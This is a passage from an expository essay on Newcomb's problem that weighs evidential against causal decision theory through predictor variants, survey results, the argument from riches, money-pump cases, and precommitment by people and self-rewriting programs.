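Neal argues that taking both boxes is right in these realistic cases, and he uses the smoking example to try to persuade one-boxers. The tickle defense lets EDT recommend smoking because the desire to smoke already reveals the gene. Neal therefore changes the example so that everyone has the same desire to smoke and the common cause (a "lesion" in his version) affects which decision rule people follow. The desire to smoke then no longer reveals who has the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal still finds it clear that one should smoke, since abstaining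 does nothing to prevent cancer.

He next describes what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. If most would take one box, it puts the million in everybody's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which.

Suppose you think the two shares equally likely and consider yourself a typical Torontonian. If you take one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority is

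(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer in Toronto leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. One-boxers still expect more money than two-boxers do, because each person takes their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

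This is awkward for EDT, which recommends the same choice here as in the ordinary problem because the evidence is the same. It is less awkward for critics of CDT who care about which choosers end up with more money, because they can take both boxes in Toronto and still take one in the ordinary problem, where one-boxers do better than two-boxers from the same population.

For the ordinary problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The predictor is 80% accurate there, perhaps because it uses church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. You don't know which of these it uses or how your background affects your thinking. Neal says that if you found out exactly how your choice and the forecast were connected, you would clearly do best to take both boxes, whatever the connection was. He concludes that you should take both even if you don't find out.

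Ahmed rejects this step in reply to a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, who imagined that a single gene explained the predictor's success. Your choice is evidence about the box before you learn which variant of the gene you have, but not afterwards. Ahmed says that choosing before and choosing after are different problems, and that assuming the difference doesn't matter begs the question against EDT. His reply is consistent, so realistic detail alone won't persuade a committed evidentialist. But such detail does make it harder to dismiss the argument for two-boxing by saying that ordinary intuitions fail when the predictor is a mysterious being.

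### Predicting by simulation

Sorting people into groups is unlikely to produce a predictor who is almost never wrong. Neal argues that such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. Nobody can do that now, and he allows that it may never be possible. Even philosophers who have defended one of the choices in print for decades could work out the forecast before choosing, so inviting only them may not make prediction easier.

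His argument relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. If it is true, an accurate simulation of a participant is conscious, and its experience is indistinguishable from hers. Someone looking at the boxes therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. If she is simulated, her choice causes the prediction, so even under CDT the million counts as an effect of taking one box.

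Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, and she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulated chooser or the real one. Suppose also that she cares only about how much money the real participant takes home, whichever of the two she is. This is how taking one box compares with taking both:

| | Effect on the real participant's money |
|---|---|
| She is the simulation | $1,000,000 more |
| She is the real participant | $1,000 less |

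The comparison in the first row holds fixed whatever the real participant goes on to do. By the causal formula, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. It stays better as long as her probability of being simulated is above 1 in 1,001.

The result depends on whose money she cares about. If she wants only money she herself can spend, the simulated chooser gains nothing from either choice, so only the second row matters and CDT favors taking both boxes by $500. She might care about the real participant because she regards that person as herself, but many philosophers would question this. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 27% of 1,016 philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation, and 54% thought this would be death. If the real participant is someone else, caring about her winnings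 violates the condition that only one's own money counts.

Functionalism is controversial too. In the same survey, 33% of 1,020 philosophers accepted or leaned toward it as a view of consciousness. But the argument doesn't require her to be confident in it. If she gives it a 10% chance, and would think herself equally likely to be simulated or real if it were true, her probability of being the simulation is 5%. One-boxing is then better by $49,050 on average (0.05 × 1,000,000 − 0.95 × 1,000). To justify two-boxing by rejecting functionalism, she would have to be almost certain that it is false.

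A more serious objection is that the simulation changes the problem. The simulated chooser deliberates before the predictor fills the box, and her choice affects what goes into it, which a genuine case rules out. Neal anticipates this objection and claims that one-boxing is right *if* the scenario counts as legitimate. If it doesn't, and he is also right that only simulation can give near-perfect accuracy, then Mackie was right that no situation fits the usual description. Either way, CDT would not have given bad advice in a genuine problem with a near-perfect predictor. A critic can resist this conclusion by finding another way to predict people that well.

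If the predictor runs several less reliable simulations to improve its forecast, a participant may do best by choosing at random.

### How people choose

In most surveys before 2020, a majority chose one box. Greene and colleagues review three of these surveys in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. In 1974, *Scientific American* invited readers to send in their answers after it had discussed the problem and given an argument for each choice, and 652 replied. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, with just 19 people. Some of them may have thought their choice could influence the earlier prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to rule this out with their imaginary computer program, but only about a dollar was at stake.

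Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 members of philosophy departments around the world to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which included a question on Newcomb's problem, and 1,785 (23%) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Of these, 1,071 gave a view on the problem, and the rest skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough.

Greene and colleagues ran two online experiments with US residents. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine has already put $1,000,000 in their bank account if it predicted they would refuse the offer, so refusing corresponds to one-boxing. The machine has made two million predictions without error. The researchers kept only participants who followed the instructions and answered every comprehension question correctly, which left 99 of 343 in the first experiment and 92 of 320 in the second.

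| Respondents | Number | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 483 (74%) | 169 (26%) |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 17 (89%) | 2 (11%) |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 26 (65%) | 14 (35%) |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 334 (31%) | 418 (39%) |
| Greene and colleagues, first experiment | 99 | 84 (85%) | 15 (15%) |
| Greene and colleagues, second experiment | 92 | 31 (34%) | 61 (66%) |

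The remaining philosophers were undecided or gave some other answer. Two-boxing was much more popular among the 48 respondents who specialize in decision theory, 73% of whom favored it.

The two game-show experiments used nearly the same story, but the majority chose differently in each. For the second, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about people before they arrive, and recruited from a different website. They also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to think about what happens when the machine is wrong. Greene and colleagues suspect that the extra questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had described a similar predictor and still found that most people took one box. They suggest that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection until something draws their attention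 to the other outcomes. This is plausible, but the researchers made all three changes at once, and each experiment excluded about 71% of its recruits. Making one change at a time would be a better test.

The researchers also asked what participants would prefer to learn if they woke up the next morning having forgotten their choice. Causal theorists such as Joyce say that a two-boxer should hope to learn that she took one box, because she would then probably be rich. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. So most of them don't seem to have separated good news from good choices the way Joyce does.

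### What the numbers can show

A choice can be popular without being rational. Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' views might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tended to converge on the truth, but they think it's unclear whether it does. The decision theorists have presumably thought harder about the problem than most people. But they may have learned it from teachers who favored CDT, or gone into the field because they found causal reasoning attractive. We can't tell from the 73% figure which of these explanations is right, and with 48 people, one person changing their answer would move it by about two percentage points.

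The argument that a theory of rational choice should respect people's evidential intuition rests on two doubtful claims. The first is that most people take one box, which Greene and colleagues say their second experiment undermines. The second is that taking one box reveals an evidential intuition. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that anyone facing the problem should have at least a little credence that the choice affects the money. If the choice did determine the contents, taking one box would win $999,000 more than taking both, so CDT recommends taking one box to anyone whose credence in this is more than 0.1%. Such a person can take one box for purely causal reasons and still give the same survey answer as an evidentialist.

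The numbers are relevant to whether Newcomb's problem can serve as a failure test for CDT, because neither choice has nearly as much support among philosophers or the public as studying has in the exam example.

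## Whether ending up poorer shows that causal decision theory fails

Critics of CDT can argue from the payoffs, without relying on surveys or intuitions. One-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, although both want as much money as they can get. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, reports that one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers with the question in his title, and philosophers now call this argument by that name.

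### The argument from riches

The argument has three premises:

1. One-boxers leave richer on average than two-boxers, and anyone can see this in advance.
2. Money is the only thing a chooser in Newcomb's problem wants.
3. A rule for choosing is defective if the people who follow it foreseeably do worse, by their own aims, than people who follow some other rule.

CDT tells people to take both boxes, so it is defective.

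Premise 2 is part of the problem, and causal theorists generally accept premise 1. But Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that premise 1 still needs the assumption that the participants are right about the predictor. In Nozick's original story you have "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but your confidence alone doesn't imply that one-boxers come out richer.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns critics against defending it with the claim that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. An act's expected return in this sense is its evidential expected value, so the critic would be assuming that EDT is correct. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which the critic proposes that one-boxers are richer because they choose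 rationally and two-boxers don't.

### What each chooser could have had

Lewis denies that two-boxers turned down a million dollars. There was no million in front of them when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He agrees with Gibbard and Harper that if someone is good at predicting behavior and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis calls these people "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice caused the reward.

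Joyce similarly argues that two-boxing makes the best of the chooser's situation. On this view, the chooser should compare her winnings with what she could have won from the same two boxes, not with the winnings of people whose boxes held more.

| | Opaque box usually holds | Usual winnings | What the other choice would have won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
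| Two-boxer | nothing | $1,000 | $0 |

By this comparison, only the two-boxer did as well as she could.

Wells supports the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone she judges to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and green-eyed Green takes both boxes. Blue makes $1,000,000 a month and Green makes $1,000, but nobody would conclude that Blue is the better decision maker. Blue is rich because of his eye color, and he gives up $1,000 each month by not taking both boxes.

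Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. He thinks this property explains one-boxers' wealth the way eye color explains Blue's. He argues that you can learn about rationality from people's winnings only by comparing people who had equal opportunities.

The analogy is good but imperfect, because Blue's eyes have nothing to do with how he decides. He would have found full boxes whatever decision rule he followed. The predictor can use the neural property only because it correlates with a particular choice. If that property reflects how a person reasons, someone who reasoned differently would probably have found different contents in the box. So a critic can say that one-boxers are rich because of the way they choose, even though taking one box doesn't enrich them.

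Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend the argument from riches, rely on average returns alone. They think it is rational to follow a strategy that is irrational under CDT if everyone knows that it will do better on average than the one CDT recommends. A causal theorist will answer that one-boxers have the higher average only because the boxes they face contain more money, and that a chooser can't change which boxes she faces. The dispute then returns to whether only an act's effects give reasons for choosing it.

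Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, makes a different objection to the reply, which he calls the "opportunity defence" because it depends on the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to make more. In a Frankfurt case, somebody stands ready to force an agent into a certain choice but never has to, because the agent makes that choice anyway. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't also use the opportunity defence. Two-boxers who reject that view of Frankfurt cases can still use it.

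### Lewis's standoff

Lewis did not think his reply should convince one-boxers. He had hoped to show that both sides must accept that a predictor could make rational people poor, whichever theory of rationality is correct. To test this, he imagined a predictor that leaves the million only for people it expects to make the choice that *EDT* counts as irrational.

The story contradicts itself. If one-boxing is irrational under EDT, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. Taking one box is then excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational under EDT. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is irrational under EDT. If the choices are equally good under EDT, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so the choices aren't equally good.

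A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem expects, while choosing, that the choice she considers irrational has been richly rewarded. An evidentialist can't be in that position. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, because an evidentialist can consistently deny that the predictor rewards irrationality and he can consistently affirm it.

The dispute between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) is a standoff only while the box is opaque. Evidential reasoners who can see the contents take both boxes, as in the case where the predictor threatens to reveal them. Greene notes that followers of EDT and CDT therefore both tend to end up poor when the two boxes are transparent, so someone willing to leave a visible $1,000 behind could taunt either group for being poor.

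### Whether the test is fair

Losing money in a case rigged against a theory does not show that the theory is defective. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, observe that for any decision theory there is a possible problem that pays people simply for following a different theory. No theory can win the most money in every possible case, so it would be unreasonable to demand this.

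Greene's fairness criterion excludes such cases. He calls a case theory-extensional if its rewards and punishments do not essentially depend on which decision theory the agent uses. Paying people for being evidential decision theorists would violate this condition. Newcomb's problem meets it because the predictor puts the million in the opaque box for anyone it expects to take only that box, whether that person followed evidential decision theory, had a hunch or misunderstood the rules.

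Greene therefore denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. He says that if taking both boxes is rational because of its effects, its defenders should simply accept that rational people end up poorer in this problem. Lewis can accept this, because his reply requires only that the choice the predictor rewards is in fact irrational.

Critics often use a stricter version of the criterion, under which payoffs may depend only on what an agent decides or would decide, and not on anything else about her, such as how she reaches the decision. Bluecomb fails this test because eye color affects the payoff. Newcomb's problem passes, but it fails Wells's test of equal opportunity because people who are going to take both boxes rarely get a chance at the million. The two sides disagree about whether a person's predictable way of choosing is part of her performance or part of her circumstances.

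### What it means to do well

A fictional two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* concludes that rationality shows in long-run wealth *creation* rather than long-run wealth. Roughly, the one-boxer collects a million that was already there, while the two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever she was going to get. This preserves a connection between rationality and riches, but someone who thinks only the final balance matters has little reason to accept it.

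Greene would test decision making roughly as a pharmacologist tests a drug. The experimenter varies one thing, controls for everything that it does not affect, and records what happens to the outcome. In decision theory the experiments are imaginary, and the description of the case determines their results. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter varies:

- If she varies the act, the prediction stays the same, and people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than they would have otherwise.
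- If she varies the decision theory, the predictor examines people who already follow the theory they are testing. Those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get a million, and the others tend to get a thousand.

Greene's success-first view is that we should vary the decision theory while keeping ability, belief and luck the same. The people who do best should then be the most rational. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, but Greene finds it odd to think that her rationality could too.

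A success-first theorist's recommendations differ from EDT's. In the smoking example, neither a person's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the gene. People whose theory tells them to abstain get cancer just as often and miss the pleasure of smoking, so a success-first theorist recommends smoking. When both boxes are transparent, a success-first theorist favors a rule of taking only one, which both CDT and EDT reject.

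A causal theorist can accept the results of all these experiments. She only has to deny that the most profitable theory to follow is also the correct theory of rational action. Greene's intuition that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance counts against her, but she can reply that the predictor's policy is the hindrance in Newcomb's problem.

Sjölander gives a formula for the success of a theory. He takes the viewpoint of a policy maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, for instance through education, and asks which would give the highest average utility. In Newcomb's problem the score of a theory d is

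E(U(d)) = x × A(d) + z × (1 − Y(d))

Here x is the visible sum and z is the large one. A(d) is the share of people who would take both boxes if everyone followed d, and Y(d) is the share the predictor would expect to take both.

Suppose a policy maker can impose either causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) on everyone. Under CDT, everyone takes both boxes. Under EDT, everyone takes only one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the share of people predicted to take both boxes when the policy maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. CDT scores higher if Δ is less than x/z, where x is the guaranteed amount in the transparent box and z is the amount that may be in the opaque box. With the usual amounts of $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 0.001.

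| Δ | CDT's score minus EDT's |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | −$9,000 |
| 0.5 | −$499,000 |
| 1 | −$999,000 |

If a population's decision theory has even a slight influence on the forecasts, EDT does better. The theory would have such an influence if the predictor used eye movements, body language or brain activity that reflected how people reason. If the predictor used only age, sex and education, Δ would be zero and people using CDT would each get $1,000 more than people using EDT.

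Neal's predictor, which sorts people into groups, could be of the second kind. Suppose it kept using each group's old figures after the policy maker converted everyone to EDT. The forecasts would stay the same, everyone would leave the $1,000 behind, and the population would be poorer. So the predictor's past accuracy doesn't show that teaching people to take one box would make them richer.

Sjölander's comparison assumes that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses. He also shows that choosing at random could beat both theories. This can happen if forecasts of two-boxing become more common slowly at first, then quickly, as the probability of taking both boxes rises.

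His metric makes precise the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer, but it evaluates a policy, not the choice of someone whose box is already full or empty. A causal theorist advising the policy maker would recommend teaching people to take one box whenever Δ is above 0.001, because the teaching would then cause more boxes to be full, but she could still take both boxes when making the choice herself.

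### A case in which evidential theory does worse

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could ask one-boxers why they aren't rich, and found none. Wells thinks he has found one. The earlier example, in which an evidential reasoner pays to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box, is not such a case, because she still ends up richer than a causal reasoner after paying.

In Wells's case, which he calls Newcomb Coin Toss, a distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether a box will contain a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Buying gets you nothing extra. After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy it and sets a light accordingly:

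| Box contains | Forecast | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Check | You take it for free | On |
| Check | You buy it | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Invoice | You take it for free | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Invoice | You buy it | Off |

You may look at the light before you choose, at no cost. If you want to choose without looking, you must pay $2,000.

Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that an evidential reasoner sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor must have forecast this, and the only case that fits has a check in the box, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the probability of a check is only two-thirds, and the expected value is ⅔ × 6,000 − ⅓ × 4,000 = $2,667. Because this is less than $3,000, she buys the box.

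If the light is off, taking the box for free means a sure loss of $4,000. Buying has an expected value of ⅓ × 3,000 − ⅔ × 7,000 = −$3,667, so she buys again.

She can foresee all this before she looks. If she looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees and lose 0.5 × 7,000 − 0.5 × 3,000 = $2,000 on average. If she pays not to look, she will take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, and lose $1,000 after the fee, so she pays. A causal reasoner looks and then takes the box for free, because buying it can't change what is inside, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that they make the same choices if the predictor is 99% accurate.

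Each of them gets the check half the time, and the coin settles this before the predictor acts. So the evidential reasoner can't blame her losses on worse opportunities, and Wells concludes that they come from irrational choices.

One objection is that the evidential reasoner loses only because she can't commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causal reasoner can't commit in advance either and still makes money, so her inability to commit doesn't explain why she does worse than he does.

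*Mind* published both Wells's argument and a reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. The reply denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which evidential reasoners end up poorer than causal reasoners despite having the same opportunities. It derives four problems from his example and argues that evidential reasoners do at least as well in each.

Because there are two stages, evidentialists can also use a defense that causal theorists often use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that a series of choices is rational if each choice is rational, because nobody controls the whole series at once. The evidential reasoner chooses correctly at each stage by her own standard. A causal theorist who uses this view to defend CDT against objections about sequences can't easily reject it here.

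Even if Wells is right, his argument counts against evidential decision theory, not against one-boxing, because a person could take one box for some other reason and still take Wells's box for free.

### A seller who can predict the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a causal reasoner loses money that he could have kept by doing nothing. Nobody loses money in Newcomb's problem, since even a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty gets $1,000.

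A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. If she predicted that he would buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. They both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains the money. On average he loses 25 cents to the seller (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). He would lose nothing by declining, which is what EDT recommends.

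CDT nevertheless recommends buying. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would take box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted no purchase. Each box contains $3 unless she predicted that he would take it, so his probability that box 1 is full is p₀ + p₂, and for box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be a half or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

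| p₁ | p₂ | p₀ | Causal value of box 1 | Causal value of box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −$0.25 | $1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The causal formula uses the credences the buyer has before he takes his own choice into account. Once he has paid for a box, he learns from his choice that it is probably empty, and he agrees with the seller that he has made a bad deal.

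The standard reply to the argument from riches is much weaker here. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say that there was no million to be had, but here at least one box always contains $3. When the seller predicts correctly, the buyer loses $1, the worst possible result, and would have made $2 by taking the other box. A causal theorist can answer that someone who declines to buy, as the seller predicted, also does badly because she passes up two full boxes, but unlike the buyer, she loses no money.

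Oesterheld and Conitzer also think this case matters more in practice than Newcomb's problem. Few people would pay strangers a million dollars for taking one box, but anyone who can predict causal reasoners well enough has a financial motive to make them this offer.

One more step makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He could refuse, then buy nothing and lose nothing. But on Monday he treats his choice on Tuesday like any other future event, expects to buy a box, and so expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20. Philosophers call a set of offers that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

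A causal theorist can again say that rationality applies to each choice and not to the sequence. She could also modify CDT so that the buyer follows the plan for both days that he would have adopted on Monday. Buying nothing leaves him 20 cents better off than paying to cancel, so he would refuse to pay. But neither reply helps with the basic offer, which involves only one choice.

### How far the causal defenses reach

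The buyer would be safe only if the seller could predict his choice no better than chance. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time about which box he will take, and reduces the prize to $2.10. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = $0.05, but she makes an average of 1 − 0.45 × 2.10 = $0.055 per sale. Many people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

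Some causal theorists let an agent's credences change while she deliberates. Like the man in Death in Damascus, the buyer finds that whichever box he leans toward, the other looks better. He may end up equally inclined to take either. But each box then has a causal value of $0.50, as in the top row of the table, so he still buys one.

Joyce holds that either option is permissible after this kind of deliberation, and that regretting the choice afterwards doesn't make it irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frank Arntzenius, who gives a similar account of deliberation, thinks the regret does count against the choice. Even if Joyce is right, the buyer loses money as long as the seller can predict how he breaks ties. Ratifiability doesn't help him either, because all three options fail that test here, although two-boxing passes it in Newcomb's problem. Even declining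 fails, because a buyer who is sure he will decline should expect both boxes to be full.

Randomizing can prevent the loss. If the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, he has at least an even chance of getting a full box and gains $0.50 or more on average. But standard CDT gives him no reason to toss it. When he considers the boxes equally good, tossing the coin is worth as much to him as picking one, so CDT also permits him to break the tie alphabetically, which the seller can predict.

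Greene suggests a possible repair while discussing a version of Death in Damascus in which the man can pay $1 to let an unpredictable coin choose his city. About half of those who pay survive, and nearly all the others die. If Joyce is right that deliberation ends in a tie, the man's real options are a predictable and an unpredictable way of breaking it. CDT could then recommend the coin because it is less likely to send him where Death is waiting. By the same reasoning, CDT would recommend that the buyer toss a coin.

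The seller can respond by watching for coin tosses and emptying both boxes whenever she sees one. Tossing a coin would then cause the buyer to lose his dollar, so a buyer who follows CDT won't toss one and will face the original choice again. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that noticing a coin toss is harder than predicting a choice. Leaving the boxes empty because she predicts a toss works less well for the seller, since a buyer who expects this will buy nothing.

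Randomizing protects a causal reasoner who has a private source of randomness and whose version of CDT tells him to use it, but not a deterministic program whose code the seller can read. A causal theorist could say that such a program isn't following CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this reply unsatisfactory, and it would leave CDT with no advice for an agent that knows it is predictable.

The most promising defense they discuss changes the buyer's credences instead. He might consider several probabilities for each box being full rather than just one, including a 75% chance that box 1 is empty and a 75% chance that box 2 is. If he judges each option by its lowest expected value across these probabilities, buying either box is worth −$0.25, so he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better under every probability he considers.

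A causal theorist can therefore avoid losing money to the seller and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But she has to give up ordinary expected utility and accept that it can be rational to refuse two bets when it is certain that at least one would win. Oesterheld and Conitzer count this as a substantial change and consider their offer a "devastating" counterexample to the standard theory. Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argue more generally that solutions to unstable decision problems are hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

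## Theories that take one box, and the choice between an act and a disposition

CDT recommends taking both boxes to someone who is standing in front of them. But if the predictor has not yet examined someone, CDT recommends that she commit to taking only the opaque box, if she can. The predictor will probably notice her commitment and put the million in that box, so committing helps cause the money to be there.

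### Committing before the prediction

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, including about people who have committed themselves. Before the prediction, the causal values are:

- commit to one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- don't commit, and take both boxes later: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

After the prediction, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever her credence that the opaque box is full.

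So a causal reasoner should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to commit herself before the prediction and nothing to do so afterwards.

A plan to take one box isn't enough, because the agent knows she will reconsider once the boxes are in front of her. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the AI researcher Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved the ability to make resolutions they can't go back on. A contract could also bind her. In an example from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes her pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. After signing, she will take one box, because taking both would leave her $1,000 worse off. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing before the prediction is worth $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 for not signing. Signing after the prediction would cost her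 $300,000 and gain her nothing, so she refuses.

All this assumes that her commitment influences the forecast. The influence can be slight, as with Sjölander's policy maker, because committing is worthwhile under CDT if it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Whether a good commitment makes the later act rational

Most participants never get the chance to commit, but some philosophers think they should still do what they would have committed to. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) cites David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham for the idea of judging an act by what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, which may be hypothetical. By this standard one-boxing is right, because at that earlier time committing to one box has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for committing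 to two.

The standard causal view is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. One of Yudkowsky's examples supports this distinction, although he favors one-boxing. A superintelligence offers you box A with $1,000 or box B with $2,000, and will kill your daughter unless you choose by alphabetical order without considering the consequences. It would be rational to turn yourself into someone who chooses this way if you could, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a rational basis for choosing.

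Yudkowsky replies that the superintelligence rewards a way of thinking, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it foresees. He also argues that the time of the decision shouldn't matter. If the predictor is equally good at foreseeing early commitments and last-minute decisions, people who take one box win the same amount whenever they made up their minds. A causal theorist will answer that committing early causes the box to be filled and deciding late does not. Yudkowsky accepts that this is the root of the disagreement.

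A causal reasoner may seem inconsistent if she wants to bind herself to an act that she will later think is a mistake. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted, but her preferences don't change. She always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and she commits to one box only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational advice can change with time in this way.

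This answers the charge of inconsistency, but an agent who relies on commitments has to anticipate the problem and may have to pay to bind herself. In the contract example, someone who predictably takes one box without a contract expects $990,000, while the causal reasoner who signs expects $690,000.

### A causal reasoner that can rewrite itself

A computer program could commit itself to taking one box for free by changing its own code. Yudkowsky describes a program that follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem soon. It can keep its code or add an exception that makes it take one box in that problem. If the predictor is nearly perfect and will examine the new code, CDT recommends adding the exception, because doing so causes a payoff of about $1,000,000, while keeping the old code causes one of about $1,000.

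However, the new program would not take one box against every predictor. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Monday and expects to meet two predictors on Thursday. One will read its code on Tuesday. The other copied its code on Sunday and will use that copy to decide on Wednesday whether to fill the box.

| Predictor's information | Effect of Monday's rewrite on the forecast | Rule that CDT recommends adopting |
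|---|---|---|
| Code read on Tuesday | The rewrite can change it | Take one box |
| Code copied on Sunday | None | Take both boxes |

The second predictor fills the box after the rewrite, but it bases its forecast on Sunday's copy of the old code, which the program can no longer change. Whatever the forecast, a rule of taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than a rule of taking one. A good predictor can work out from the copy that the program will adopt the two-box rule, so it will leave the box empty.

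The same limit applies to threats. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmailer who can read a trading program's source code and predict perfectly what it will do. He can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. If he hasn't yet obtained the code, the program can protect itself by rewriting its code to refuse. If he already has the original code, a rewrite can't affect his forecast, so CDT recommends that the program remain willing to pay.

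Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory that recommends its own replacement is unlikely to be the correct theory of rational choice. The alphabetical example weakens this argument, because any theory that judges choices by their results would recommend its own replacement to save the daughter. They need to show that Newcomb's problem is a fairer test than the alphabetical example, and causal theorists dispute this.

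### Evidential theory and the smoking lesion

An evidential reasoner takes one box without having to commit herself in advance or change how she makes decisions. The usual objection is that the same reasoning leads to bad choices when the evidence comes from a disease. The smoking lesion, a version of the smoking example, makes the comparison with Newcomb's problem exact. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. The cancer also occurs in 1% of people without the lesion, and smoking is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer $1,000,000.

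| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Abstain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

With the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, if everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, abstaining is worth $990,000 under EDT and smoking is worth $11,000, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because smoking is worth $1,000 more whether or not the agent gets cancer. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent person must either take one box and abstain or take both boxes and smoke.

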